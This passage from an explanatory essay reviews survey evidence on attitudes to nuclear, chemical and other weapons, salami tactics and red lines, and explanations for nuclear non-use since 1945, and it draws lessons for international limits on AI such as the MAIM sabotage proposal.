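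### How people judge weapons

Schelling thought it mattered that gas and nuclear weapons differ in kind from other weapons. Surveys can test whether people judge weapons by type or by the harm they do. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) surveyed 1,046 US adults from an online panel in January 2023, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read about a conflict between Japan and both China and Russia, in which the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory.

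This was a conjoint experiment, in which the researchers varied several features at random to estimate the effect of each one separately. The features were the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and chose one from each pair. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating with the other features held constant.

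| Change in the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapon | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapon | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapon | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapon | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapon | −0.91 |
| "Many" instead of "some" deaths | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" instead of "some" deaths | −0.57 |
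| 95 instead of 65 percent chance of success | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most and weapon type second. Respondents' own ratings fit this order, since 71 percent called casualties very important to their choice and 58 percent said the same of weapon type. But in the table, switching from a conventional to a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon lowers approval more than going from "some" to "a massive amount" of deaths. The ranking therefore depends on the measure, and probably also on how the researchers worded the casualty levels.

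The number of deaths also affected approval less when the weapon was nuclear. Raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" reduced approval by 0.72 points for a conventional strike but by only 0.30 for a nuclear one. Yoeli and colleagues' story about executions produced a similar pattern. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65 percent chance, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike.

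People may still be reacting partly to consequences. They may imagine more deaths when "a massive amount" are caused by a nuclear weapon, and they may also think of radiation or nuclear retaliation. Allison and colleagues asked whether the enemy would respond with a major counterattack. About 87 percent expected one after a conventional strike and 88 percent after a chemical strike, so the likelihood of retaliation does not explain why people preferred conventional weapons. But the researchers did not ask how severe people expected the retaliation to be.

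The results also do not show a taboo, meaning a moral prohibition that people barely consider breaking. Respondents had to choose one strike from each pair, and when one of the two was nuclear, they chose it 33 percent of the time. On average they only "somewhat disapproved" of nuclear strikes, and surveys about nuclear use alone have found mixed evidence for a taboo.

Surveys also disagree on which weapon people dislike most. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in *The lesser evil?*, surveyed 2,350 Americans and Britons and found more aversion to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, possibly because people associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states. If people judged weapons only by destructive power, we would expect more aversion to nuclear weapons. The finding therefore supports the view that the category matters, but also suggests that the strength of the reaction depends on what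 a survey brings to mind.

Some people also hide their opinions. Using three list experiments, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, estimated that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstate their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. In a list experiment, each person reports only how many items on a list they support, and one group's list includes an extra, sensitive item. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people who support the sensitive item, without any individual having to admit it.

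These people help uphold the norm because they expect others to disapprove of them if they do not. That can be enough for a self-enforcing limit, which does not require everyone to believe in it. But it may also make the norm more fragile, because some apparent supporters could stop upholding it if they learned that others privately agreed with them.

Neither kind of survey asked people to coordinate with anyone or to predict how a rival government would see the line. The surveys are more useful as evidence of the political damage a leader might suffer at home. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which polling data changed politicians' views on foreign policy and public opposition made military officers more cautious about recommending force. But all of their own respondents were American, so we cannot infer from their results how much political damage a Chinese leader would expect.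 Leaders may also judge weapons differently from the people they govern. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, reports substantial differences between the two groups.

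## How do rivals wear down a clear line?

A government can weaken a limit that everyone recognizes without openly breaking it. One way is through salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to Hungary in the late 1940s. The Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed he had incited his rivals to abandon one part of their party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

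In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling credited children with the idea of wearing down a limit in small steps. A child whose parents tell him not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If they allow that, he stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before. Then he wades, goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

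Governments can do the same because no state responds to everything. Schelling noted that a country is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Every commitment therefore has a threshold below which it does not operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. A rival can look for that threshold by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If the rival meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident. Otherwise it does more of the same and treats the first incident as a precedent.

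Suppose two states limit some activity to 100 units, and one of them exceeds the last accepted level by 10 percent each quarter. It reaches 110 units, then 121, and about 214 after two years. Suppose also that a confrontation would harm the other state as much as a 20-unit increase. The largest step is about 19.5 units, so no single step justifies a confrontation, although the total increase does almost six times as much harm as a confrontation would.

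The rival could protect itself by measuring every step from the original 100 and responding in the second quarter, when the excess passes 20. But it would be starting a dispute over 11 units after accepting 10, and the other state could reply that 110 had become the normal level. A rival that foresaw all eight steps would respond to the first, so the tactic depends on doubt about what comes next. Maass finds that the tactic is more attractive when an expanding state can calm fears of further advances. It is also more attractive if retaliation would be damaging and the victim is unlikely to reverse the gains.

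Slicing works best on a continuous scale. Schelling wrote that it requires "no sharp qualitative division between a minor transgression and a major affront". This favors bright lines over graded limits. A cap on training compute can erode even if no one breaches it, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. But even a rule that seems yes-or-no can leave room for argument, as the child's parents found with "in the water".

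### Going around the line

Since 1918, there have been only a few series of repeated land seizures from the same victim, including Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the seizures in the Spratly Islands over several decades. States more often take one limited gain and stop. The political scientist Dan Altman calls this a fait accompli, in which a state takes something without permission and hopes the other side will accept the loss rather than escalate. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), he compares it to grabbing a man's wallet and betting he will not fight to get it back.

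The gamble often succeeds. Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend a victim. His later book, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests have become less common since 1945, but small seizures have continued, and miscalculated ones have started many of the wars since then.

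In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) argues that four weaknesses make a red line easy to exploit. Nothing distinguishes an arbitrary line from nearby points, so going slightly past it looks harmless. An imprecise line leaves doubt about which acts cross it, and an incomplete one leaves a rival another way to reach the same end. If violations are hard to verify, a rival can cross the line undetected.

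Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either a place where the border was ambiguous or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. Since most territory is neither, this suggests that challengers look for unclear lines. But the other third of the seizures took place outside these gray areas, so clarity alone did not protect those victims.

The Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949 shows how both sides can exploit the same line. Neither wanted to fire the first shot, and the rule against shooting held, but it did not prevent the crisis. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin, which left the Western powers to choose between shooting their way in and giving up the city. They flew in supplies instead, which the Soviet Union could stop only by shooting at the aircraft.

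This kind of contest requires both sides to be reluctant to use force. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* objects that India and Pakistan have often been willing to fight each other, and that fear of nuclear escalation better explains their restraint. In 2016, for instance, Indian forces crossed into Pakistani-held territory to attack militants but kept the operation well below the scale that might provoke a nuclear response. A state can therefore cross one line and still stop at another that is more dangerous to cross.

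### What do bright lines cost?

A rival facing a bright line knows how far it can go. Maass (2025) describes aggressors who undermine other states while staying short of international law's "relatively clear red lines" on armed force. Because threats of punishment may not deter such conduct, he recommends responses that make it fail. Letting rivals go right up to a line is acceptable if the line lies well before the real danger. Rivals also have reason to go right up to a graded limit, which adds a dispute about whether they have gone slightly over.

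A clear line may also imply permission for everything it leaves out. When the US government singled out uranium enrichment above 90 percent as a decisive sign that Iran was building a bomb, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that the government seemed to be tolerating work on warhead design and testing. After President Barack Obama drew a red line at chemical weapons in Syria, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) published a complaint that the distinction was arbitrary and morally questionable, given how many people were dying by other means. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) criticizes governments for preferring tangible indicators in their policy toward Iran and paying too little attention to Iran's goals, which determine whether an activity is dangerous.

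Legal scholars call this problem the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and it forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. "Do not drive unreasonably fast" is a standard, which fits each case better but needs a judge to apply it afterward. Rival states have no such judge, so they may do better with a cruder rule.

A single breach can do more damage to a bright line than to a graded limit. Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then fighting for Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because nothing would distinguish Texas from what they had already been allowed to take. A state that slightly exceeds a tonnage limit has not shown that the limit means nothing. Public lines also put pressure on the state that draws them. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) point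 out that an adversary can ignore such lines, although they do not think the United States should give up redlines altogether.

### Would a vaguer threat deter more?

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower's administration left unclear whether the United States would defend Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists. It said its response would depend on whether an attack seemed to be part of an assault on Taiwan. Schelling thought uncertainty could help a defender who sometimes reacted where it did not have to. An occasional "booby trap placed at random" might then partly substitute for a reliable tripwire.

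Whether a secret line restrains a rival more than an announced one depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a state chooses in advance how far to advance on a scale that ends at 80. It gains 1 for every unit and incurs a single penalty if it passes the point at which its rival responds. If the rival announces a line at 60 and the penalty is 100, the state stops at 60. If the rival keeps the line secret, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80, each unit beyond 40 adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of the penalty. The expected loss of 2.5 per unit exceeds the gain of 1, so the state stops at 40.

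If the penalty is only 30, an announced line at 60 still holds, because a state that went on to 80 would gain 20 and lose 30. But with a secret line, each extra unit gains the state 1 and adds only 0.75 to its expected penalty, so it goes to 80. Vagueness therefore helps a defender whose threat is severe and believable, and hurts one whose threat is modest. It also increases the chance of an accidental clash, since an innocent state may not know what its rival considers a breach.

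A government can define a line clearly, to avoid disputes about what counts as a breach, but keep its threatened response vague so that it isn't committed to a particular punishment. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy named ground-to-ground missiles among the Soviet weapons he would not accept in Cuba, but said only that "the gravest issues" would arise if they were there. The warning did not stop the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba.

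Altman favors physical tripwires over declarations and cites the Western troops in West Berlin. They were too few to defend the city, but an invader would have had to attack them. Inspectors at a data center could serve as a similar tripwire for AI. A government might add computers one by one, but expelling the inspectors would be sudden and visible. Altman warns, however, that placing a tripwire can itself be provocative.

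### What would trigger sabotage of an AI project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will not let a rival gain dominance through AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state should therefore expect such a bid to fail and refrain from making one.

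A state can carry out sabotage alone, so it need not wait for a partner as the witnesses in Hoffman and colleagues' model do. But the target has to know where the line is to stay behind it. "A bid for dominance" describes an intention, and much of the work involved might look like ordinary commercial progress.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), governments would have to define such a line clearly, monitor it and communicate it, and it would have to relate to the action they want to prevent. One example is training a model that reaches some advanced level of ability in cyberattacks. But ability rises gradually, and even the developer may not know how capable a model is until after training it. Rivals would also need to see into each other's projects. That requires security weak enough for states to watch and sabotage the projects, but strong enough to keep out terrorists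 and other thieves.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, also objects that the proposed red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise questions whether rivals could see what should provoke them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone "who doesn't get the word".

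*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* goes further and denies that MAIM has a stable outcome. A simple example suggests that this claim is too strong. Suppose restraint is worth 40 to a state, a successful bid for dominance 100, and a sabotaged bid −20. Restraint is then the better choice if sabotage is more than 50 percent likely to succeed. If dominance is worth 1,000 instead, that likelihood has to exceed 94 percent. MAIM can therefore be stable, but the more a government thinks it would gain from dominance, the more certain it must be that its rivals would notice its bid and stop it.

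Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's project as an imminent threat to their survival. Stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into a system of deterrence. Their argument is a good reason to expect sabotage threats, but it makes the need for a clear trigger more urgent. If states are going to attack each other's projects anyway, each needs to know which projects would provoke an attack.

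Nuclear history suggests that agreement on a trigger may be slow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that analysts still disagree about which signs, such as enriching uranium above 20 percent, would show that a state had reached the threshold of a nuclear weapon. A state can act on its own judgment without a shared line, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But a self-enforcing limit is supposed to make the target stop beforehand, and neither country had.

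### How can a breached line be restored?

Restoring a line is usually harder than defending it. Schelling distinguished deterrence, in which a state makes a threat and waits, from "compellence", in which it must act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. The state therefore needs a form of pressure it can sustain for a long time and a deadline for its demand. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Harry Truman stopped supplying the French army until it withdrew. This worked without a shot being fired because the French depended completely on American supplies.

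Limited force can also restore a line. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied positions near Kargil. According to South Asian Voices, India attacked as soon as it detected them but kept the fighting on its own side of the line. Pakistan gave up its gains, though American diplomacy also played a part. India's restraint mattered because it showed that India wanted to restore the line and was not using the breach as a reason to advance.

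In *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, Kilgour and Zagare (2007) model why such a response need not lead to escalation. A challenger starts a conflict because it expects the defender to concede. If the defender unexpectedly responds in kind, the challenger may hold back from escalating because it now expects the defender to match that too. A small response is therefore most useful when a larger one is also credible. When both sides know each other's preferences, a defender can reliably deter a determined challenger only if its threats are credible at both levels. A state whose only threat was to destroy a rival's data centers would have no credible response to a small violation.

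A quick response also helps, because a violator has most reason to fear retaliation just after the breach. In October 1962 Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba within a week of learning about the Soviet missiles there. Pressure and a private US promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey restored the line six days later, when the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba.

Retaliation also has to end. In Myerson's prisoners' dilemma, a player who cheats gains 2 in one round, then loses 1 in each round of mutual aggression that follows. If the game continues, two rounds of retaliation only cancel the gain, while three make cheating a loss for a player who is patient enough. Both players can then return to restraint. But they have to agree on when the retaliation is over, and the old line is the obvious one to return to only if neither side has accepted a new one.

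Some breaches of an AI limit would be hard to undo. A government can withdraw troops from a valley, but it cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a forbidden model it has trained. Its rival might suspend its own restraint until it caught up, which would remove the first government's advantage but leave two forbidden models. It would be easier to reverse a breach that lasts only while a system is running, such as letting a machine control a weapon without human approval.

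## Why have nuclear weapons not been used since 1945?

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. The nuclear powers have not joined any general treaty against doing so, and several have fought long wars against countries without nuclear weapons and lost some of them. This bright line is the most famous limit that states have kept without an outside enforcer. Whether it offers much hope for limits on AI depends on why states have kept it, and scholars disagree about that.

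### Five explanations

The most familiar explanation is deterrence through fear of retaliation, which may also protect a country without nuclear weapons if it has a nuclear ally. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, point out that deterrence requires both a terrible punishment and a believable threat to carry it out, and that the two do not always go together. When President Eisenhower's administration threatened massive retaliation in the 1950s, critics accepted that the damage would be terrible but doubted that a president would order it, since it could mean national suicide.

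Nuclear weapons may also have gone unused because they have rarely been useful. If conventional weapons can destroy a target, a commander gains little from using a nuclear weapon, which also spreads radiation and alarms other governments.

The political scientist T. V. Paul attributes the restraint to a tradition of non-use, which states uphold out of self-interest and concern for their reputations, whether or not they think using nuclear weapons is wrong. A leader who broke the tradition would look reckless and set a precedent that others might follow.

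Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, thinks revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a taboo, which leaders either came to share or expected the public to enforce by condemning anyone who broke it. Some scholars think a taboo can allow an exception when a state's survival is at stake, much as most people allow killing in self-defense. Others reply that a prohibition with exceptions is not a taboo.

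Schelling's Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), describes the line between nuclear and other weapons as a convention. He thought nuclear weapons were unique largely because people perceive them as unique. He noted that "conventional", the word we use for most other weapons, can mean either "ordinary" or "established as if by agreement". On this view the line is a focal point, which a leader can respect even while thinking it arbitrary. Schelling also spoke of a taboo and a tradition, so his account overlaps with Paul's and Tannenwald's. In Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, Tannenwald says the most important restraint is that people think of nuclear weapons as different.

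| Explanation | Why leaders hold back | When restraint should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | They fear retaliation | The enemy and its allies cannot retaliate |
| Little military use | Other weapons work as well | A nuclear strike would work much better |
| Tradition | Use would hurt their reputation and set a precedent | The gains outweigh those costs |
| Taboo | They or their publics think use is wrong | Rarely, whatever the gains |
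| Convention | Everyone expects everyone else to treat nuclear weapons as a separate kind | Someone uses one and the expectation breaks down |

The precedent of non-use can restrain even a government with no moral objection to using nuclear weapons, but one breach can make the next more attractive. Suppose a government values the gain from a nuclear strike in its current war at 20 and the loss from a nuclear attack on its own people at 1,000. If breaking the tradition would raise the chance of suffering such an attack later from 1 to 4 percent, the expected loss would be 30, more than the gain, and the government would hold back. If another state had already broken the tradition, the chance might already be 4 percent, and a further strike might raise it only to 5 percent. The expected loss would then be 10, and the government would strike.

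### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Schelling acknowledged that the prospect of retaliation explained much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other explanations matter most in wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

In the summer of 1950, North Korean troops drove American and South Korean forces back to a small area around the port of Pusan. The landing at Inchon in September relieved them, so President Truman never had to decide whether to save them with nuclear weapons. He also did not use nuclear weapons after Chinese armies entered the war, when the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against their use. Schelling did not recall anyone giving much weight to preserving a tradition of non-use. Nuclear weapons had gone unused for only five years, which was hardly a tradition, so something else must have restrained Truman.

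Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. Tannenwald argues that he held back largely because he worried about opinion at home and abroad. One American official had predicted that even if atomic and conventional attacks achieved identical military results, their effects on world opinion would be "vastly different". But Eisenhower may also have held back for fear of a wider war, since China's ally, the Soviet Union, had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

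The line between atomic and other weapons plainly annoyed Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that "we should break down this false distinction". In October he said the administration must somehow "remove the taboo". A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a document that described nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling took these statements from a history by McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. Schelling and Bundy both read the bullet remark as exhortation more than policy.

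Dulles is good evidence for the convention because he thought the distinction was false, yet it restrained him because other people believed in it. He also looked for ways to undermine it. In 1954 he and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to rescue French troops besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Bundy suggests that part of the appeal was the chance to make such bombs internationally acceptable. During the crisis over Quemoy, the United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. Firing it at an invasion fleet, far from any civilians, might have broken the convention under unusually favorable conditions, but China did not invade.

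President Lyndon Johnson took the opposite view from Dulles. In September 1964 he said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling was struck by the number because it implied that the years of restraint were an investment that a single use of nuclear weapons would destroy.

Johnson faced the question in early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces surrounded American marines at Khe Sanh. The American commander, General William Westmoreland, began planning to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam in case he needed them, and Johnson ordered him to stop. An aide who took notes at the meetings later said that Johnson feared China would enter the war, as it had in Korea, so the tradition of non-use may not have been his main reason. Goddard and Larkin cite research by Lynn Eden showing that officials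 debated nuclear use throughout the Korean and Vietnam wars, which means they did not treat it as taboo in the strict sense.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally likely to retaliate on its behalf. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later recalled that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had asked him to look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. Powell's planners found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one armored division spread out in the desert. The United States was also winning with conventional weapons, so the limited military value of nuclear weapons can be enough to explain why it didn't use them. Schelling thought the real test of restraint would have come if Iraq had devastated American forces with chemical weapons. He was confident that if the president had then decided to escalate, the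 military would have chosen nuclear weapons over chemical ones, because it trained with nuclear weapons and despised poison.

Schelling found Soviet behavior in Afghanistan more impressive. The Soviet Union lost a long and humiliating war there in the 1980s, yet he never heard or read any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Nuclear weapons would have been a poor way to fight scattered guerrillas, so this case is not conclusive either. Still, Dulles had openly promoted their use in the 1950s, and by the time of this war hardly anybody raised the option. Better conventional weapons explain part of that change, but the growing record of restraint probably contributed too.

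### Why is a small nuclear weapon still nuclear?

By the end of the 1950s, American engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional ones. If leaders had objected only to the scale of destruction, they could have accepted small nuclear weapons and ruled out large ones, as some military planners thought they should. But the line continued to cover nuclear weapons of every size.

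Schelling had heard two arguments for treating even small nuclear weapons differently from conventional ones. Some people simply felt that nuclear weapons were different and thought anyone who had to ask why would not understand the answer. Others argued that once one side had used small nuclear weapons, the war would have no natural stopping place before the large ones. A limit of one kiloton, the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT, would be no easier to justify than a limit of two. They wanted to keep a firebreak, a gap between two kinds of action wide enough that the first does not gradually lead to the second.

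The debate over the neutron bomb tested this argument. The bomb is a small weapon that kills with a burst of neutrons and does relatively little damage to buildings. Opponents objected to it because it seemed so usable. They feared that it would tempt commanders who would never consider using any other nuclear weapon, and that larger weapons would follow. President Jimmy Carter postponed production in 1978, but the Reagan administration later built some.

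The same worry extended to explosions that would harm nobody. Engineers proposed using nuclear explosives to dig harbors and blast new river beds in northern Russia, and critics replied that this would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. A 1970s plan would have generated electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject it unanimously without giving an argument. However, the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than 100 peaceful nuclear explosions. People apparently had little trouble telling these from attacks, and the line against wartime use survived.

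Soviet spending is better evidence of how far the convention against using nuclear weapons had spread. Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, which would have been useless if any such war was bound to become nuclear. Meanwhile, the Kennedy administration was building up NATO's conventional forces. Schelling called these buildups a form of arms control that neither side acknowledged. Each side was spending money to be able to fight without nuclear weapons, and each could see the other doing so.

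Newer weapons make the line against nuclear use harder to hold. The American B61-12 bomb has an adjustable yield, from 50 kilotons down to 0.3, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima explosion, and may land within five meters of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with older 300-kiloton warheads, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise, low-yield ones.

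Precise, less destructive nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely if leaders hold back because nuclear war is so destructive or because killing civilians is wrong. They make it less likely if believable threats are what prevent war, and they change nothing if any nuclear use is taboo. Goddard and Larkin expect the outcome to depend on which arguments prevail. When campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, supporters of precise weapons can reply that theirs are not. The accepted line might then shift to separate precise weapons from imprecise ones instead of nuclear from conventional. An objection to harm weakens as the harm shrinks, so it cannot by itself support a line that covers nuclear weapons of every size.

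### What would the public accept?

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the taboo in a 2013 article by asking Americans about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear weapons, and either would kill a similar number of civilians. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional one 45 percent, about half did. The main reason for opposition in this study, according to Allison and colleagues, was fear of setting a precedent that would lead to nuclear strikes on the United States, and this fits a tradition of non-use better than a taboo.

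Sagan and Valentino ran a harsher test in July 2015. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, and the United States can either press on with an invasion that will kill 20,000 of its soldiers or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Their summary, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, reports that 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. In a separate group, 67 percent preferred a conventional attack that would kill as many. Making the attack nuclear therefore reduced support by 11 percentage points, which is far from a prohibition. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) reported that just over 59 percent would back a president who ordered the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million.

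Opinion polls suggest that American support for the atomic bombings has fallen sharply since the Second World War. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings in August 1945, but 46 percent in a 2015 poll thought they had been right. Sagan and Valentino point out that such polls never made people choose between sparing enemy civilians and saving their own soldiers.

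*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a similar experiment from the autumn of 2024, in which 2,957 Americans read versions of the Iran story with different numbers of soldiers at risk. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8 percent when the story did not mention American deaths to 50 percent when it put 40,000 soldiers at risk. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Most respondents still preferred the ground war, but many seem to have weighed the lives at stake rather than ruling out nuclear use. Even when the story put only 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth chose a nuclear strike.

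The researchers then offered everyone both strikes. Among people who had first considered only the larger one, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, and 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". The smaller option made crossing the line seem moderate, which is close to what opponents of the neutron bomb had feared.

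Other researchers think these scenarios overstate the public's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and the laws of war, and found that norms against attacking civilians did reduce support. Support also fell when other experimenters told respondents about the disadvantages of nuclear use. Allison and colleagues suspect they found less support than earlier studies partly because they offered a wider choice of non-nuclear weapons. Support also tends to be lower when the enemy in the scenario has nuclear weapons, as one would expect from deterrence.

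### What do officials think?

Members of the public do not order nuclear strikes. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan 2025) found that American military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than Americans in general. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like the experts. Reid Pauly's study of Cold War wargames found that participants worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers.

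But officials also respond to the public. In *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), Michal Smetana and three colleagues gave British members of parliament and American and British government employees information about public opinion. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support made them significantly more willing to endorse first use against an enemy without nuclear weapons and affected whether they thought their leaders would order a strike. *Atomic Responsiveness* reports that the effect was weaker if the enemy had already used nuclear weapons. Officials' reluctance may therefore depend partly on what they think the public wants, and a frightened public in wartime might want something different.

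### Threats and wars since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats to discourage the United States and Europe from supporting Ukraine. In November 2024 he approved a doctrine that widened the stated conditions for nuclear use. He has not carried out the threats, even though Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but Western governments warned Russia of severe consequences if it used its own. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Fear of retaliation and concern for Russia's standing with its partners could each explain Putin's restraint.

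Repeated threats might make nuclear use seem more normal. However, Smetana and Michal Onderco ran a survey experiment in Russia after the invasion and found that public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO had changed little, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*. In another of their surveys, Russians did not support even a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area, which would kill nobody. This suggests that they object to nuclear weapons as such.

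Nuclear weapons also went unused in two conflicts in 2025. In May, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days. In June, the United States attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, with its heaviest conventional bombs, although some officials doubted that these could destroy it. A nuclear weapon would have been more likely to succeed, and Iran could not have retaliated in kind. The American government faced a choice much like the one Press and colleagues had given their respondents, and it took the less reliable conventional option.

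### Without a Hiroshima

The explanations conflict less than the scholarly debate suggests. If enough people hold the taboo, even a cynical leader risks reputational damage by breaking it. Moral feeling, reputation and fear of escalation can all support the convention at once, because it requires only that leaders expect one another to treat the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as real. The explanations lead to different predictions mainly about small nuclear weapons and desperate wars, and there are few clear historical tests of either.

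Of the explanations for why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, the taboo depends most on a catastrophe like Hiroshima, and AI has not had one. The taboo grew from revulsion at the destruction of two cities. The physicist Alvin Weinberg compared the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima to a major religious holiday and hoped that such reverence would prevent another use. A lack of usefulness will not restrain AI either, because governments and companies have strong reasons to want more capable systems. Deterrence could carry over, though critics have raised doubts about threats to sabotage AI projects.

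Reputation and precedent would take time to develop. Johnson could appeal to 19 years of restraint because earlier presidents had passed up opportunities to use nuclear weapons. States that wanted a similar record for AI would have to refrain, visibly and more than once, from something they could do and would benefit from. Truman's restraint in Korea shows that such a record can begin before anyone thinks of it as a tradition.

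The convention looks most transferable to AI, because it depends on what rivals expect of each other and can grow without a treaty. But an AI convention would need a category that rivals could recognize as easily as a nuclear explosion. The nuclear convention also restrains only the use of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to it while building more than 30,000 strategic nuclear weapons between them, so it is a closer precedent for limits on how governments use AI systems than on which systems they build.

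## Why did the ban on chemical weapons hold in some wars and fail in others?

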